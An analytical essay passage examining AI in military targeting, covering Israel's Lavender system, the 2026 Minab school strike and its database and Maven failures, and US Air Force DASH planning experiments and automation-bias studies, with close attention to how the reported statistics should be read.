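The accuracy of the earlier analysts is one possible baseline, and the right one for the IDF's claim that its tools reduce errors. Before the war, analysts had to confirm a target with at least two independent sources and keep the information up to date. A senior officer and a military lawyer then reviewed the target. Nobody has published the error rate of that process. The process also dealt mainly with a few hundred well-researched people and places, while Lavender's list consisted mostly of junior suspects about whom much less was known. A fair test would give the same names to analysts with and without the software and allow both groups the same time.

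Kohavi's comparison instead uses output, an increase from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. That 730-fold increase doesn't measure quality, and growth on that scale can raise the number of errors even if the error rate falls. The extra targets are also a benefit only if they are worth attacking, and one of Abraham's sources called the low-ranking suspects "garbage targets". Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF who believes that Western armies must adopt AI, told the Post that AI had transformed the pace of targeting but probably not the quality.

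Civilian harm is best measured against what would have happened without the system. If the army would have left most junior suspects alone, each person it killed because of a wrong flag is an additional death. The old analysts' error rate is irrelevant to those cases because the analysts would never have examined these people.

Lavender's effect is difficult to judge because the army might have bombed other targets without it. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* cites military statements that 1,329 of the 2,687 targets hit in the first five days of the war were "power targets", a category that sources said included high-rises, banks and universities. Those strikes came before Lavender received general approval, and the officer who spoke of garbage targets still thought them more ethical than high-rises bombed for deterrence. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National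 Security of America argued in the Post that finding enemy forces faster shortens a war and so reduces casualties. Militants the army failed to find could also have kept fighting.

Even so, the army could hardly have attacked thousands of junior suspects in their homes without some way of finding them. This comparison should include both the deaths caused by mistaken flags and the deaths of families beside correctly identified men. The orders of October 2023 made both more likely. To estimate the system's contribution, investigators would need to know how the army would have carried out the same orders with only its old target bank and its analysts.

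## The Minab school strike of 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, US missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school was already in an American database, where an old entry described the building as part of a naval base. Gospel and Lavender, by contrast, proposed new targets to Israeli officers.

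Satellite images, missile fragments and the school's own website show much about the site and the weapon, but almost everything known about the decision comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg, CNN and the New York Times. Many other outlets have repeated these accounts, so there are far more articles than independent sources. The two fullest accounts are Bloomberg investigations that the Los Angeles Times ran as *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (June 2026) and *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (September 2026).

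### A school beside a naval base

Satellite images from 2013 show the school building inside a naval compound of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). By 2016, a partition separated the school from the compound, according to PolitiFact. The September investigation found that the walls and separate entrances were finished by 2017, and it describes a 2018 image showing brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. In December 2025, dozens of people appeared to be playing in the yard, according to Antena 3's *Culisele atacului american*, a Romanian version of CNN's reporting. The school also had a website and had been visible online for years, according to a Reuters investigation published in The Business Standard as *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

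Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, told Congress that the school stood on an active IRGC missile base, according to Yeniçağ's *ABD'nin İran'daki okul katliamında istihbarat raporları görmezden gelinmiş*. An Iranian-American journalist said in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* that the school taught the children of IRGC sailors, and accused Iran of using civilians as shields. Even if true, these claims would not make the pupils a lawful target.

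The physical evidence points to an American attack, although the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility and President Trump initially suggested that Iran was to blame. Just Security reports that missile fragments were consistent with a Tomahawk, a US Navy cruise missile, and that no other country in the war was known to operate Tomahawks. Reuters found that the school and at least six buildings in the neighbouring compound were the only places hit within 5 kilometres over three days. This suggests that the missile did not go astray and that someone had chosen the school building as a target along with the rest of the base.

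Published death tolls run from about 150 to nearly 200. Much of the difference seems to come from whether 168 is the number of children killed or the total number of dead. CNN quoted Iranian state media as reporting that 168 children and 14 teachers died, 182 in all. An Iranian deputy foreign minister later gave 168 as the total, including parents and teachers, according to Tehran Times' *Iran to pursue legal case over US strike on Minab school*. If he was right, the total of 182 includes the teachers twice and the parents as children.

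Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. The other 36 could plausibly be school staff and parents who were hurrying to the building at the time, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) describes. Bloomberg's September figures of more than 150 dead and at least 123 children are close to Amnesty's. The true total is probably between 156 and 168, though Iran controls the site and most of the records.

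### The 2019 note

American targeting staff rely on the Modernized Integrated Database, or MIDB, which dates from the 1980s and often depends on manual entry. Under Pentagon doctrine, it is still the authoritative source for target and no-strike lists. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the database could not meet current needs. A more automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule.

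Bloomberg's sources said an intelligence analyst noticed in 2019 that the Minab site had changed and left a note about it in a digital tool. The tool had no link to MIDB, so the note never reached commanders. Others reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but none updated the database. The New York Times had earlier reported that the analyst thought the building looked like a school and told one other person.

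Accounts differ on how old the intelligence was. The New York Times reported that targeting staff used seven-year-old imagery, while CNN's sources said the information on the IRGC site was more than ten years old. Both could be true if the written entry was older than the picture. But a picture from about 2019 would have shown the walls and probably the playground, since both were there in 2018. If the seven-year figure is correct, old imagery cannot be the whole explanation, because reviewers had a picture that contained the evidence and either missed it or did not act on it.

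A former intelligence officer who served in the 1999 Kosovo war suggests a likely reason in *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*. After hundreds of targets, an analyst struggles to examine the next one afresh, and keeping an existing assessment is easier than arguing for a change. The officer acknowledges that this is speculation, but it fits the repeated reviews that Bloomberg describes.

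Neglected records were also common. In the mid-2010s, some of the targeting data on Syria was 10 or 20 years old. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, the intelligence agencies set out to update several thousand target records there, and the essential work took more than a year.

### The days before the war

The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials told Bloomberg this left less time to finalise each target. CNN's sources said analysts were updating thousands of records but had not finished when the bombing began. The analysts started with mobile targets and sites that most threatened American forces, such as missile launchers and aircraft, and left fixed sites like the one in Minab for later.

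The targeting software warned its users, according to three people who spoke to CNN. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) describes alerts that marked outdated information for re-verification. Antena 3 adds that a senior officer had to approve a site flagged this way before it could join the target list. Senior commanders disregarded the warnings. Two of the three sources said the commanders did so to move faster, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

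Bloomberg's September investigation describes the role of the Maven Smart System, which by then was central to American targeting. Staff loaded the Minab site into Maven with its old label, and the site was among the targets recommended for the first day. Work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier conflicts now took several minutes. Officials said that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on the software and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, although it is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame.

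The CNN and Bloomberg accounts are hard to reconcile. CNN's sources say commanders overrode a correct warning, while Bloomberg's say staff trusted a machine to warn them and took the lack of a warning as reassurance, which is a form of automation bias. Both accounts can be true if the warnings appeared in one program while some staff worked in another, or if different people made the two mistakes.

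The commanders' decision to override the warnings only loosely resembles algorithm aversion. According to CNN, they did not doubt that the records were old, but accepted the risk because they wanted to move quickly. Many other records were also old, so the warning did little to distinguish the school from those entries.

Two human checks might have caught the mistake. The first was target vetting, which is optional. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it for the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable." Central Command did vet targets before the war, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says it is unclear whether anyone started the process.

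The other check was a review by specialists in preventing civilian harm, who map where civilians are around a site and look for ways to strike it that are less dangerous to them. These reviews were not mandatory but had become routine in recent years. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the teams of these specialists, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. The team did not review the Minab site, which officials blamed partly on the cuts and partly on a decision to leave the team out of planning.

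### The unpublished investigation

Cooper appointed an Air Force general from outside Central Command to investigate. By March, a preliminary inquiry had found that officers created the strike's coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to a New York Times report carried by the Oman Observer, *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026). One of Bloomberg's sources said that the general submitted the full report in April. On 19 May, Cooper told Congress that the inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026).

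As of mid-October, the Pentagon had not published its report on the strike. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that Hegseth's advisers intended to hold it until after the elections at the earliest. The Pentagon appears not to have released it by early November and says the investigation is continuing.

Members of Congress have asked about both the software and the database. In March, more than 120 Democrats asked Hegseth how far US forces had used AI in the Iran strikes and whether he would investigate Minab as a war crime. A July letter to Hegseth, published by Senator Tim Kaine's office, raises the analyst's 2019 concerns and the repeated revalidation of the school as a target in the years that followed. In October, more than 70 Democrats sent further questions about civilian casualties. The House version of the annual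 defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of its completion. That deadline would have little effect while the Pentagon maintains that the report is incomplete.

The only official finding so far comes from the United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran. In September it found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in a second strike elsewhere. The mission said US forces had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure went "beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the report is not binding, and the White House dismissed it. The finding does not depend on how much of the work Maven did, because the duty to verify a target is the same whether a person or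 a program proposes it.

### Humans, software and the space between them

Soon after the strike, critics blamed AI. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported the opposite view for Semafor on 18 March. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told him that the compound probably came from a target list that Americans had built over decades. AI mostly helped the military find unknown or moving targets, so it had little to do with a fixed site already on the list. Human analysts had missed the changes in the satellite images and had either missed or failed to record the public information about the school.

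Later reports support this account of where the wrong label came from. The entry predates Maven, and The New Indian Express found nothing in the available reporting to establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would be unlikely to make such an error because it can take in far more information than people can. He notes, citing Reuters, that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. His argument compares the analysts who handled the file with a tool that, as far as anyone has reported, nobody used on it. The software in use relied on the existing label and helped move the site onto the first day's list.

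The September accounts mainly explain why the error went uncorrected. Officials told Bloomberg that reviewers' confidence in the military label stayed high at every stage. If the reviewers all worked from the same entry, their agreement added little evidence that the label was correct. "Over-reliance" on Maven is harder to assess, because the officials did not say how many people expected it to catch errors or what those people would otherwise have checked. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said that users of such tools often develop expectations that differ from the contract terms.

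The role of language models is also uncertain. The Decoder relays earlier reports that Claude, a model made by Anthropic and built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets for the first day. Albergotti describes Claude as having a smaller role, scanning and summarising documents. Neither account shows that Claude handled the file on the Minab site.

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led Project Maven, told Bloomberg that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, which would rule out blaming old data or new software. He also said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. If he is right, Central Command was short of expertise well before the recent cuts to civilian protection staff.

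### When prediction becomes cheap

*Prediction and Judgment* (2022), by the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay, helps to connect the two explanations. They treat AI as a way to lower the cost of prediction, which they define as using the information one has to fill in what one lacks. A decision also requires data to predict from, and judgment about which outcomes matter and which risks are acceptable. In economics, when one input becomes cheaper, the inputs used alongside it become more valuable, so they expect AI to make good data and human judgment more important in war.

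Much of the Minab case fits this argument. Maven made it quick to assemble and rank targets, but identifying the building depended on a record that someone had to correct. A commander also had to judge whether to strike a site with an old record, weighing the value of speed against the chance of killing civilians. By then the Pentagon had cut the staff who specialised in the risk to civilians.

Faster ranking also increases the number of mistakes caused by bad data, by allowing more strikes. If 1 per cent of the entries for fixed sites wrongly describe a civilian building as military, 100 strikes will hit one such building on average, and 1,000 strikes will hit ten. A better ranking program would not help unless it could also detect the false entries.

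Some software can predict which records are wrong by comparing old and new satellite images. This complicates the argument, because prediction can then improve the data as well as use it. Albergotti's sources said that the military already has such tools, but that a human reviewer would normally have to notice something odd before requesting the comparison. Goldfarb and Lindsay's point about judgment still holds, since someone has to decide how many sites to check and whether to hold off on a doubtful one.

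### The same target under other conditions

#### A slower campaign without AI

Removing AI but keeping the same database would probably not have saved the school. Reviewers looked at the building several times between 2019 and the war and left the label in place, even in the first reviews, when they had no opening assault to prepare for. The American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 was an earlier case of the same failure. *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets* recounts that the embassy had moved a year earlier, but nobody had entered its new location in the military database. Several agencies repeated the original mistake when they validated the building as a Yugoslav arms office. Commanders then were also trying to reach a goal of 2,000 targets.

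A slower tempo could have helped if analysts had spent the extra time on fixed sites. The North Korean update indicates roughly how long they might have needed. If "several thousand" targets meant 3,000 and the work took a year, updating 1,000 would take four months at the same pace. A delay of a few days might have changed nothing in Minab unless someone had prioritized the site. But more time would also have given commanders less reason to override the warnings, and if CNN's sources are right, that might have been enough to prevent the strike.

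Maven may have mattered mainly by speeding up targeting. Without it, the staff might not have been able to prepare 1,000 targets for one day. The school could still have been on a shorter target list, because the IRGC's navy was a high priority for Central Command.

#### The same speed with an automatic check

Experts who spoke to Bloomberg suggested automatically comparing each target with public sources such as Google Maps and sending any anomaly to a person. This check does not require AI, since a simple program can search for schools near a set of coordinates. It would have suited Minab well because the school had appeared in public sources for years, and the program would have used information from outside the military database, unlike reviewers who started from the military label. However, it is unclear whether Google Maps marked the school before the strike, and a website or business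 listing may give an address too vague to match to one building.

The check's usefulness would depend on its search radius. A search limited to the exact building would flag few targets but could miss a school with slightly wrong map coordinates. A search within 500 metres would be more likely to find the school, but would also flag many military sites in towns. If the program flagged 50 of 1,000 targets, ten analysts who spent an hour on each could clear them in five hours. If it flagged 400, they would need 40 hours, and a commander in a hurry might start to ignore the alerts. An enemy that learned of the check could also add invented schools to public maps.

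CNN reported that commanders had already dismissed one kind of automatic warning, which is a reason for caution. A warning that a primary school occupies the target building would be harder to dismiss than a warning that the record is old, because it would be more specific and apply to fewer targets. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind targets for inconsistencies, and a person familiar with it told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. Without the number of false alarms and missed errors, that is weak evidence about how well the function works. The Pentagon announced a similar effort of its own in June.

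#### The same target before a full vetting team

A full human review would probably have caught the error if the reviewers had obtained new images, because pictures from two months before the war showed people apparently playing in the yard. Former officials say vetting includes checking new imagery and disagreements about a target. The analyst's remark was such a disagreement, but the vetting team would have needed access to the tool where it was recorded. A team that consulted only the database could have approved the site again, as earlier reviewers had.

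Civilian harm specialists would have had a better chance of noticing the school because they look for civilians near the target. A school beside a naval base would concern them even if they accepted the base as a lawful target. Bloomberg's sources, however, said it was unclear whether a review by these specialists would have raised doubts about this site.

Capacity would have been a problem for either group. If checking one target takes an hour, ten people working ten hours a day would need ten days to check 1,000 targets, and the one remaining specialist at Central Command would have needed 100. Officials had only days to assess and approve the list, so they would have had to choose which sites to review. Reviewers usually choose a site because they suspect civilians use it, but nothing in the Minab record suggested a school. An automatic search of public maps could have flagged the site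 for review. If the search had flagged 50 of the 1,000 sites, the remaining specialist could have checked them in five days.

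## The US Air Force planning experiments of 2025

Nobody can repeat the Minab strike with a better database or a larger vetting team, so any claim about what would have saved the school is partly guesswork. In an experiment, researchers can give similar problems to people with and without software and compare the results. The US Air Force ran three such experiments in Las Vegas in 2025 under the name DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In the third, the Air Force judged 97 per cent of the best AI tool's plans viable, compared with 48 per cent of the plans people wrote.

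### How the sprints worked

The organisers were a team developing the Advanced Battle Management System, the Air Force's project to link sensors and weapons across the armed services. The team divides command into 52 choices, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. Each sprint dealt with one part of that scheme.

Most of the human participants were air battle managers, who direct aircraft during a fight and assign them to tasks. Canadians joined the Americans for the first and third sprints, and Britons joined for the third. Four companies sent programmers to the first sprint, and six companies sent programmers to each of the others. They worked alongside a team of military programmers. The programmers had a week or two to write a tool, and battle managers suggested improvements between simulated battles. The organisers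 kept everything unclassified so that companies could take part.

| Sprint | Task | Reported speed | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | Work out which actions are possible and permitted | Decisions seven times faster | Errors on par with people's |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Choose the best weapon for a target | Recommendations in under ten seconds | Accuracy on par with people's |
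| DASH-3, September 2025 | Draft complete courses of action | Up to 90 per cent faster | 97 per cent viable for the best tool, 48 per cent for people |

Henley (2025), writing for an Air Force public affairs office, describes the design of DASH-1 in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. Battle managers first worked through a combat scenario with their existing tools, then used the new software on similar but not identical scenarios, and assessors compared the two runs. This order favours the software, because by the second run the crews had practised the task and discussed it with the programmers. Some of the seven-fold gain in speed could come from that practice. The organisers could have separated the two effects by having half the crews use the software first.

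The tools in DASH-1 also generated three times as many valid solutions as people did, so if their error rate was the same, they generated three times as many invalid ones.

### DASH-2 and the speed figures

Choosing a weapon can involve several aircraft. One officer told DefenseScoop that a single task might need weapons on two aircraft, a third aircraft to gather intelligence, and a data link. The DASH-2 tools read each incoming order and returned a ranked list of options, often with reasons.

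Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software took under ten seconds to make its recommendations and came up with 30 times more options than people working without it. In one hour, the tools of two companies each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems.

The claim that AI was 400 times faster comes from Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team, had told reporters that human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. The reporter turned these into rates:

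- people: 3 plans ÷ 960 seconds = about 0.003 plans per second
- software: 10 plans ÷ 8 seconds = 1.25 plans per second

The second rate is 400 times the first because the software finished 120 times faster and produced 3.3 times as many plans. "Thirty times more options" compares only quantities and leaves out the waiting time. A commander who urgently needs one good plan benefits mainly from the shorter wait, while extra options help a commander who has time to compare them.

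Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, told DefenseScoop that the machines made recommendations 16 times faster. The Air Force has not explained how this figure fits with Claude's times. None of these ratios appears to include the time people need to check the plans.

Claude also warned that the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". His example, quoted in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a tool choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy weather. Breaking Defense points out that subtle errors like this are harder to catch and take more expertise to correct. Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in checks, and expected later versions to do better.

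His warning is consistent with the claim that the software was as accurate as people, because the people's plans also contained errors. But the Air Force published no human error rate for DASH-2, and it gave a figure for only one company's tool. About 70 per cent of that tool's recommendations were valid, and Ohlund said one fix to the algorithm would have raised the share above 90 per cent.

### The cost of checking machine plans

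If a tool produced 6,000 plans and 70 per cent were valid, people would have to find the 1,800 invalid ones. This is only an illustration, because the Air Force did not say whether the company with 70 per cent validity was one of the two that produced 6,000 solutions.

In practice, an officer would not check all 6,000 plans, which would take 100 hours at one minute each. The plans cover about 20 problems, so each problem has about 300 plans, 90 of them invalid. The officer could start at the top of each problem's ranked list and stop at the first plan that works. If the invalid plans were scattered at random, the officer would check 1.4 plans per problem on average.

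But software errors are often systematic. A tool that does not account for cloud will make the same mistake in every plan that relies on an infrared weapon, and may rank those plans highly because their main weakness is left out of the score. An officer will approve the first plan unless they notice the problem, in which case they may have to reject the first ten for the same reason. Fixing such an error in the software is much more efficient than catching it plan by plan. If one change raised validity from 70 to 90 per cent, the number of invalid plans would fall from 1,800 to 600.

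The 1,800 invalid plans indicate how much work the tool could create for the people checking its output, but they don't measure how many wrong attacks would follow. Whether the tool reduces errors depends on how many bad plans those people approve, and the Air Force has not published that number.

### The 97 per cent result

DASH-3 set a broader task, in which participants had to draft courses of action that included all the supporting forces. A bomber, for example, could approach a target from several directions, each requiring different arrangements for refuelling, intelligence and suppressing air defences. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that AI systems generated such plans in under a minute, while people typically took around 19 minutes. Only 48 per cent of the people's options were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 97 per cent of the best tool's.

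This compares the best of several machines with typical people. Choosing the highest score from seven teams afterwards tends to overstate the winner's ability. If seven equally good tools each got 85 per cent of plans right in the long run, and assessors tested each on 30 plans, the top scorer would get about 93 per cent on average through luck alone. A fair comparison would also select the best human crew. If seven equally good crews got 48 per cent right in the long run, the best would average about 60 per cent on a test of the same length.

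Luck therefore probably does not explain the whole gap. Real differences between the tools could matter more, but the Air Force has not published the other tools' scores. The result is evidence about AI planning in general if most of them scored 90 per cent, but only about one company if most scored 50 per cent. A military that can test several products and buy the winner has good reason to care about the best score, but it should test the winner again on new problems before relying on it.

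The human participants also had disadvantages, which Ohlund described in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. Air Force training does not usually cover the kind of scenario he used, which combined air operations with problems in space, at sea and in electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants had to use unclassified approximations of the performance data they knew from their normal work. The organisers deliberately put them under stress and gave them an hour to solve the problems.

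The software was also new to the scenario, and both sides received the same briefing of about 20 pages. Ohlund said that people forgot or misremembered parts of it under pressure, while the best tools retained everything. This gives software an advantage in war, where people often face unfamiliar problems. But a headquarters facing an electronic warfare problem could normally ask a specialist, so the 48 per cent figure is a poor estimate of how well an experienced team with the right specialists would do.

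The winning company's developers had also put all the data into a consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into something their software could use. The "under one minute" does not seem to include the time for this preparation, and the human planners apparently had no equivalent help. A fairer test would give people the cleaned-up data as well, perhaps in a searchable table. It might show that some of the winning tool's advantage came from better data preparation, which would still be useful but would not require AI to write the plans.

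The way DASH-3 handled weather may have made the test easier for the software. Henley reports that the simulation did not fully include weather, so organisers added effects such as airfield closures and delays by hand. If they did not also test whether each weapon's sensor would work in the conditions, the 97 per cent figure leaves out a known source of errors. Claude's example of a faulty plan in DASH-2 was one that ignored cloud.

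### What the Air Force has not published

The DASH-3 figures come from the team developing the programme, and no technical report appears to be public. The announcement and Ohlund's interview do not report the sample size, who judged the plans, whether the judges knew which plans came from software, or any score for people working with the tools.

The percentages imply a minimum sample size. If assessors marked each plan as either viable or not, a result of 97 per cent requires at least 29 plans, and 48 per cent requires at least 21. Even with samples that small, chance would very rarely produce such a large gap between equally good planners. But that calculation assumes the plans were independent. A tool can write 29 plans for a single problem, and they may all succeed or fail for the same reason. The number of problems therefore matters more than the number of plans, and readers can't work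 it out from the percentages.

Judges who know where a plan came from may mark it more generously or harshly, depending on what they think of AI. They also need a standard for "viable". Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, told Henley that some of the AI's outputs were "about 80% solutions", imperfect but a good starting point. The 97 per cent score is more impressive if the judges required plans to be ready to use than if they also counted plans like these, which still needed work.

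No score is available for people working with the tools, so the result is hard to apply to a real command chain. The Air Force intends people to make the final decision, and Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. Someone who starts from a good machine plan might correct its few mistakes and do better than 97 per cent. They might also make a sound plan worse or approve a bad one, and research on human-AI teams has found that the combination doesn't always perform as well as the better of the two alone. Drafting courses of action is also only one of the 13 steps in the team's model for developing an executable plan.

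DASH-3 is reasonable evidence that at least one tool, given well-prepared data, can quickly draft plans for an unfamiliar problem, and that assessors accept those plans more often than the plans of a stressed and partly inexperienced crew. It is much weaker evidence that adding such a tool would halve the errors of a well-staffed headquarters.

### An older Army test with blind judges

Military researchers have tested planning software more openly before. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) describes CADET, an older US Army tool that turns a commander's sketch of an operation into a detailed schedule of up to 500 actions. The researchers took five scenarios from past Army exercises, along with the handwritten plans staff officers had produced for them. The researchers then used CADET to plan the same operations, and a retired officer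 who reviewed the results changed no more than 2 or 3 per cent of the entries.

The researchers then made a second copy of every plan, tidying the human plans to look computer-made and adding spelling mistakes and inconsistent abbreviations to CADET's to make them look human. Nine judges, most of them serving officers, graded randomly assigned plans without knowing whether a person or CADET had written them. No judge saw two plans for the same scenario.

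CADET's plans earned a mean grade of 4.2 out of 10 and the staff's earned 4.4, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the judges disagreed widely, with a standard deviation of about 2 points, and nine judges grading four plans each could easily have missed a real difference of a point in either direction. The test shows that CADET was not drastically worse than the staff, but it does not show that the two were equally good. Kott and his colleagues had also developed the tool they were testing.

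CADET's timing figures show how much human review can reduce a computer's speed advantage. CADET ran for less than two minutes per plan, and the officer's review took about 20, for a total of about 0.4 person-hours. A human staff needed about 16 person-hours, according to estimates by people who had taken part in or watched similar exercises. CADET was at least 480 times faster counting only the computer's running time, and 40 times faster with the review included. The review took up about nine tenths of the total, so a faster computer would have saved almost no more time. These figures leave out the time needed to enter the commander's sketch.

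### Later experiments in 2026

In May 2026, the Air Force combined the three DASH tasks in an experiment called MASH. One tool recommended actions, another matched weapons to them, and a third built the courses of action. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management experiment* quotes Ohlund as saying that analysis was continuing but early trends showed much faster decisions. A captain said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier and could now finish five or six with the tool's help. By then, the team also had a week of practice.

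Linking tools in this way can multiply errors. If three tools are each right 90 per cent of the time, their mistakes are independent and nobody corrects them, only 73 per cent of the final plans will be free of error. The Air Force has not published an accuracy figure for the combined system. Henley writes in *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* that the number and quality of the plans rose remarkably in the second week, but she gives no figures for either. She also describes the operators as "expert evaluators" who gave feedback to developers sitting behind them. This is a sensible way to improve software, but people who helped shape a tool are not independent judges of its plans.

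*DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (Henley, 2026) describes another DASH sprint, held in July 2026. The research laboratory measured runs with and without the companies' tools and gave crews immediate feedback on their performance. Its scientists said the data confirmed that air and space force battle managers face the same basic mental demands. Henley gives no figures for speed, accuracy or the share of valid plans, so the 97-to-48 comparison still appears to be the only public one of its kind from the series.

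Ohlund said the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. These are closer to what commanders face, but judges will find it harder to mark a plan as valid or invalid. Scores will depend more on the judges' opinions, so it will be more important that they do not know whether a person or a machine wrote the plan.

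## Experiments on how soldiers use machine advice

The Air Force did not publish how often its battle managers approved a bad plan from the DASH tools. Two experiments come closer to measuring this, because the researchers recorded what military participants did after receiving a recommendation. Lauren Kahn, Michael Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin tested cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler tested Israeli military personnel. Both teams looked for automation bias and algorithm aversion and reported more aversion than bias, though that result depends heavily on what they counted.

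### Identifying aircraft at West Point

Kahn and colleagues ran their experiment in May 2025. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, and 236 took part in return for a tiny amount of course credit. The cadets looked at pictures of aircraft and used the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail to decide whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile. They first practised on five pictures with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right.

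Participants then saw ten test pictures, with a time limit of ten or seven seconds. In the five easier pictures, a careful participant could still see enough to work out the answer. In the harder ones, the researchers could hide one of the three features completely. After giving a first answer, participants in eight of the nine conditions received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The screen reminded them of their first answer and let them keep or change it. In the ninth condition, participants received no advice and their first answer was final.

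The message also told participants either that the adviser had been extensively tested and trained or that this work was still going on. The researchers separately randomised whether the advice was right, so it was wrong about half the time, regardless of how well tested the adviser was said to be.

The civilians came from a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, which Horowitz and Kahn ran in 2022 with the same task. They found that automation bias followed a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are especially likely to overestimate how well they understand it. For the comparison with West Point, the researchers kept only the 702 respondents who were 25 or under and had attended university.

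Cadets changed their answer to match wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and civilians did so in 9.0 per cent. The reported rates for rejecting correct AI advice were 44.4 per cent for cadets and 45.1 per cent for civilians. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets were less prone to automation bias than civilians but equally prone to algorithm aversion, and that aversion was much more common than bias in both groups. Only the first conclusion holds once the denominators of these rates are taken into account.

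### Which trials the percentages count

All four percentages come from the five easier pictures, because participants could not check the advice when a feature was completely hidden. The table shows the published counts. The rows marked "about" are calculated as if the advice was right in half of the trials and wrong in the other half, as random assignment would produce on average.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
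|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Participant switched to match wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Share of trials with wrong advice | about 8% | about 18% |
| Participant did not switch to match right advice | 229 | 718 |
| Share of all these trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Share of trials with right advice | about 89% | about 90% |

Four of the nine conditions used AI advice. With five easier pictures each, 236 cadets should have produced about 524 easier trials with AI advice, and 702 civilians about 1,560. These numbers are close enough to 516 and 1,592 that the researchers must have counted every such trial, whether the advice was right or wrong. Participants could follow wrong advice only when the advice was wrong, and counting only those trials roughly doubles the rates.

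A regression in the same paper supports the higher figures. It uses 870 trials, all with wrong advice, and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it. The predicted rate of following wrong advice is 8.3 per cent for cadets (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 per cent for civilians (15.0 to 21.3). The relevant figure for how often a wrong recommendation misled a cadet is therefore 8 per cent, not 4. By both the lower and the higher figures, cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as civilians.

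The figures for rejecting correct advice have a more serious problem. Kahn and colleagues define following advice as switching one's answer to match it. A cadet whose first answer was already correct could not switch to match correct advice, and so seems to have been counted as rejecting it. That would explain why the "rejections" make up about nine tenths of all trials with correct advice.

The practice scores give a rough idea of how many rejections were real. Cadets got 77 per cent of the practice pictures right. If their first answers in the test were equally good, they already agreed with the advice in about 199 of the 258 trials where it was right. In the other 59, their first answers would have been wrong, and they would have accepted the correct advice in about 29 trials and rejected it in about 30. These real rejections would make up 6 per cent of all the cadets' trials with AI advice,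 but half of the trials in which the advice could have helped them.

Civilians got 52 per cent of the practice pictures right, barely better than guessing between two options. The same calculation gives about 382 trials in which correct advice contradicted their first answer, and they kept the wrong answer in about 304 (80 per cent). The two groups could therefore differ greatly despite their nearly equal rates of 44 and 45 per cent, because more of the cadets' supposed rejections came from people who already agreed with the advice.

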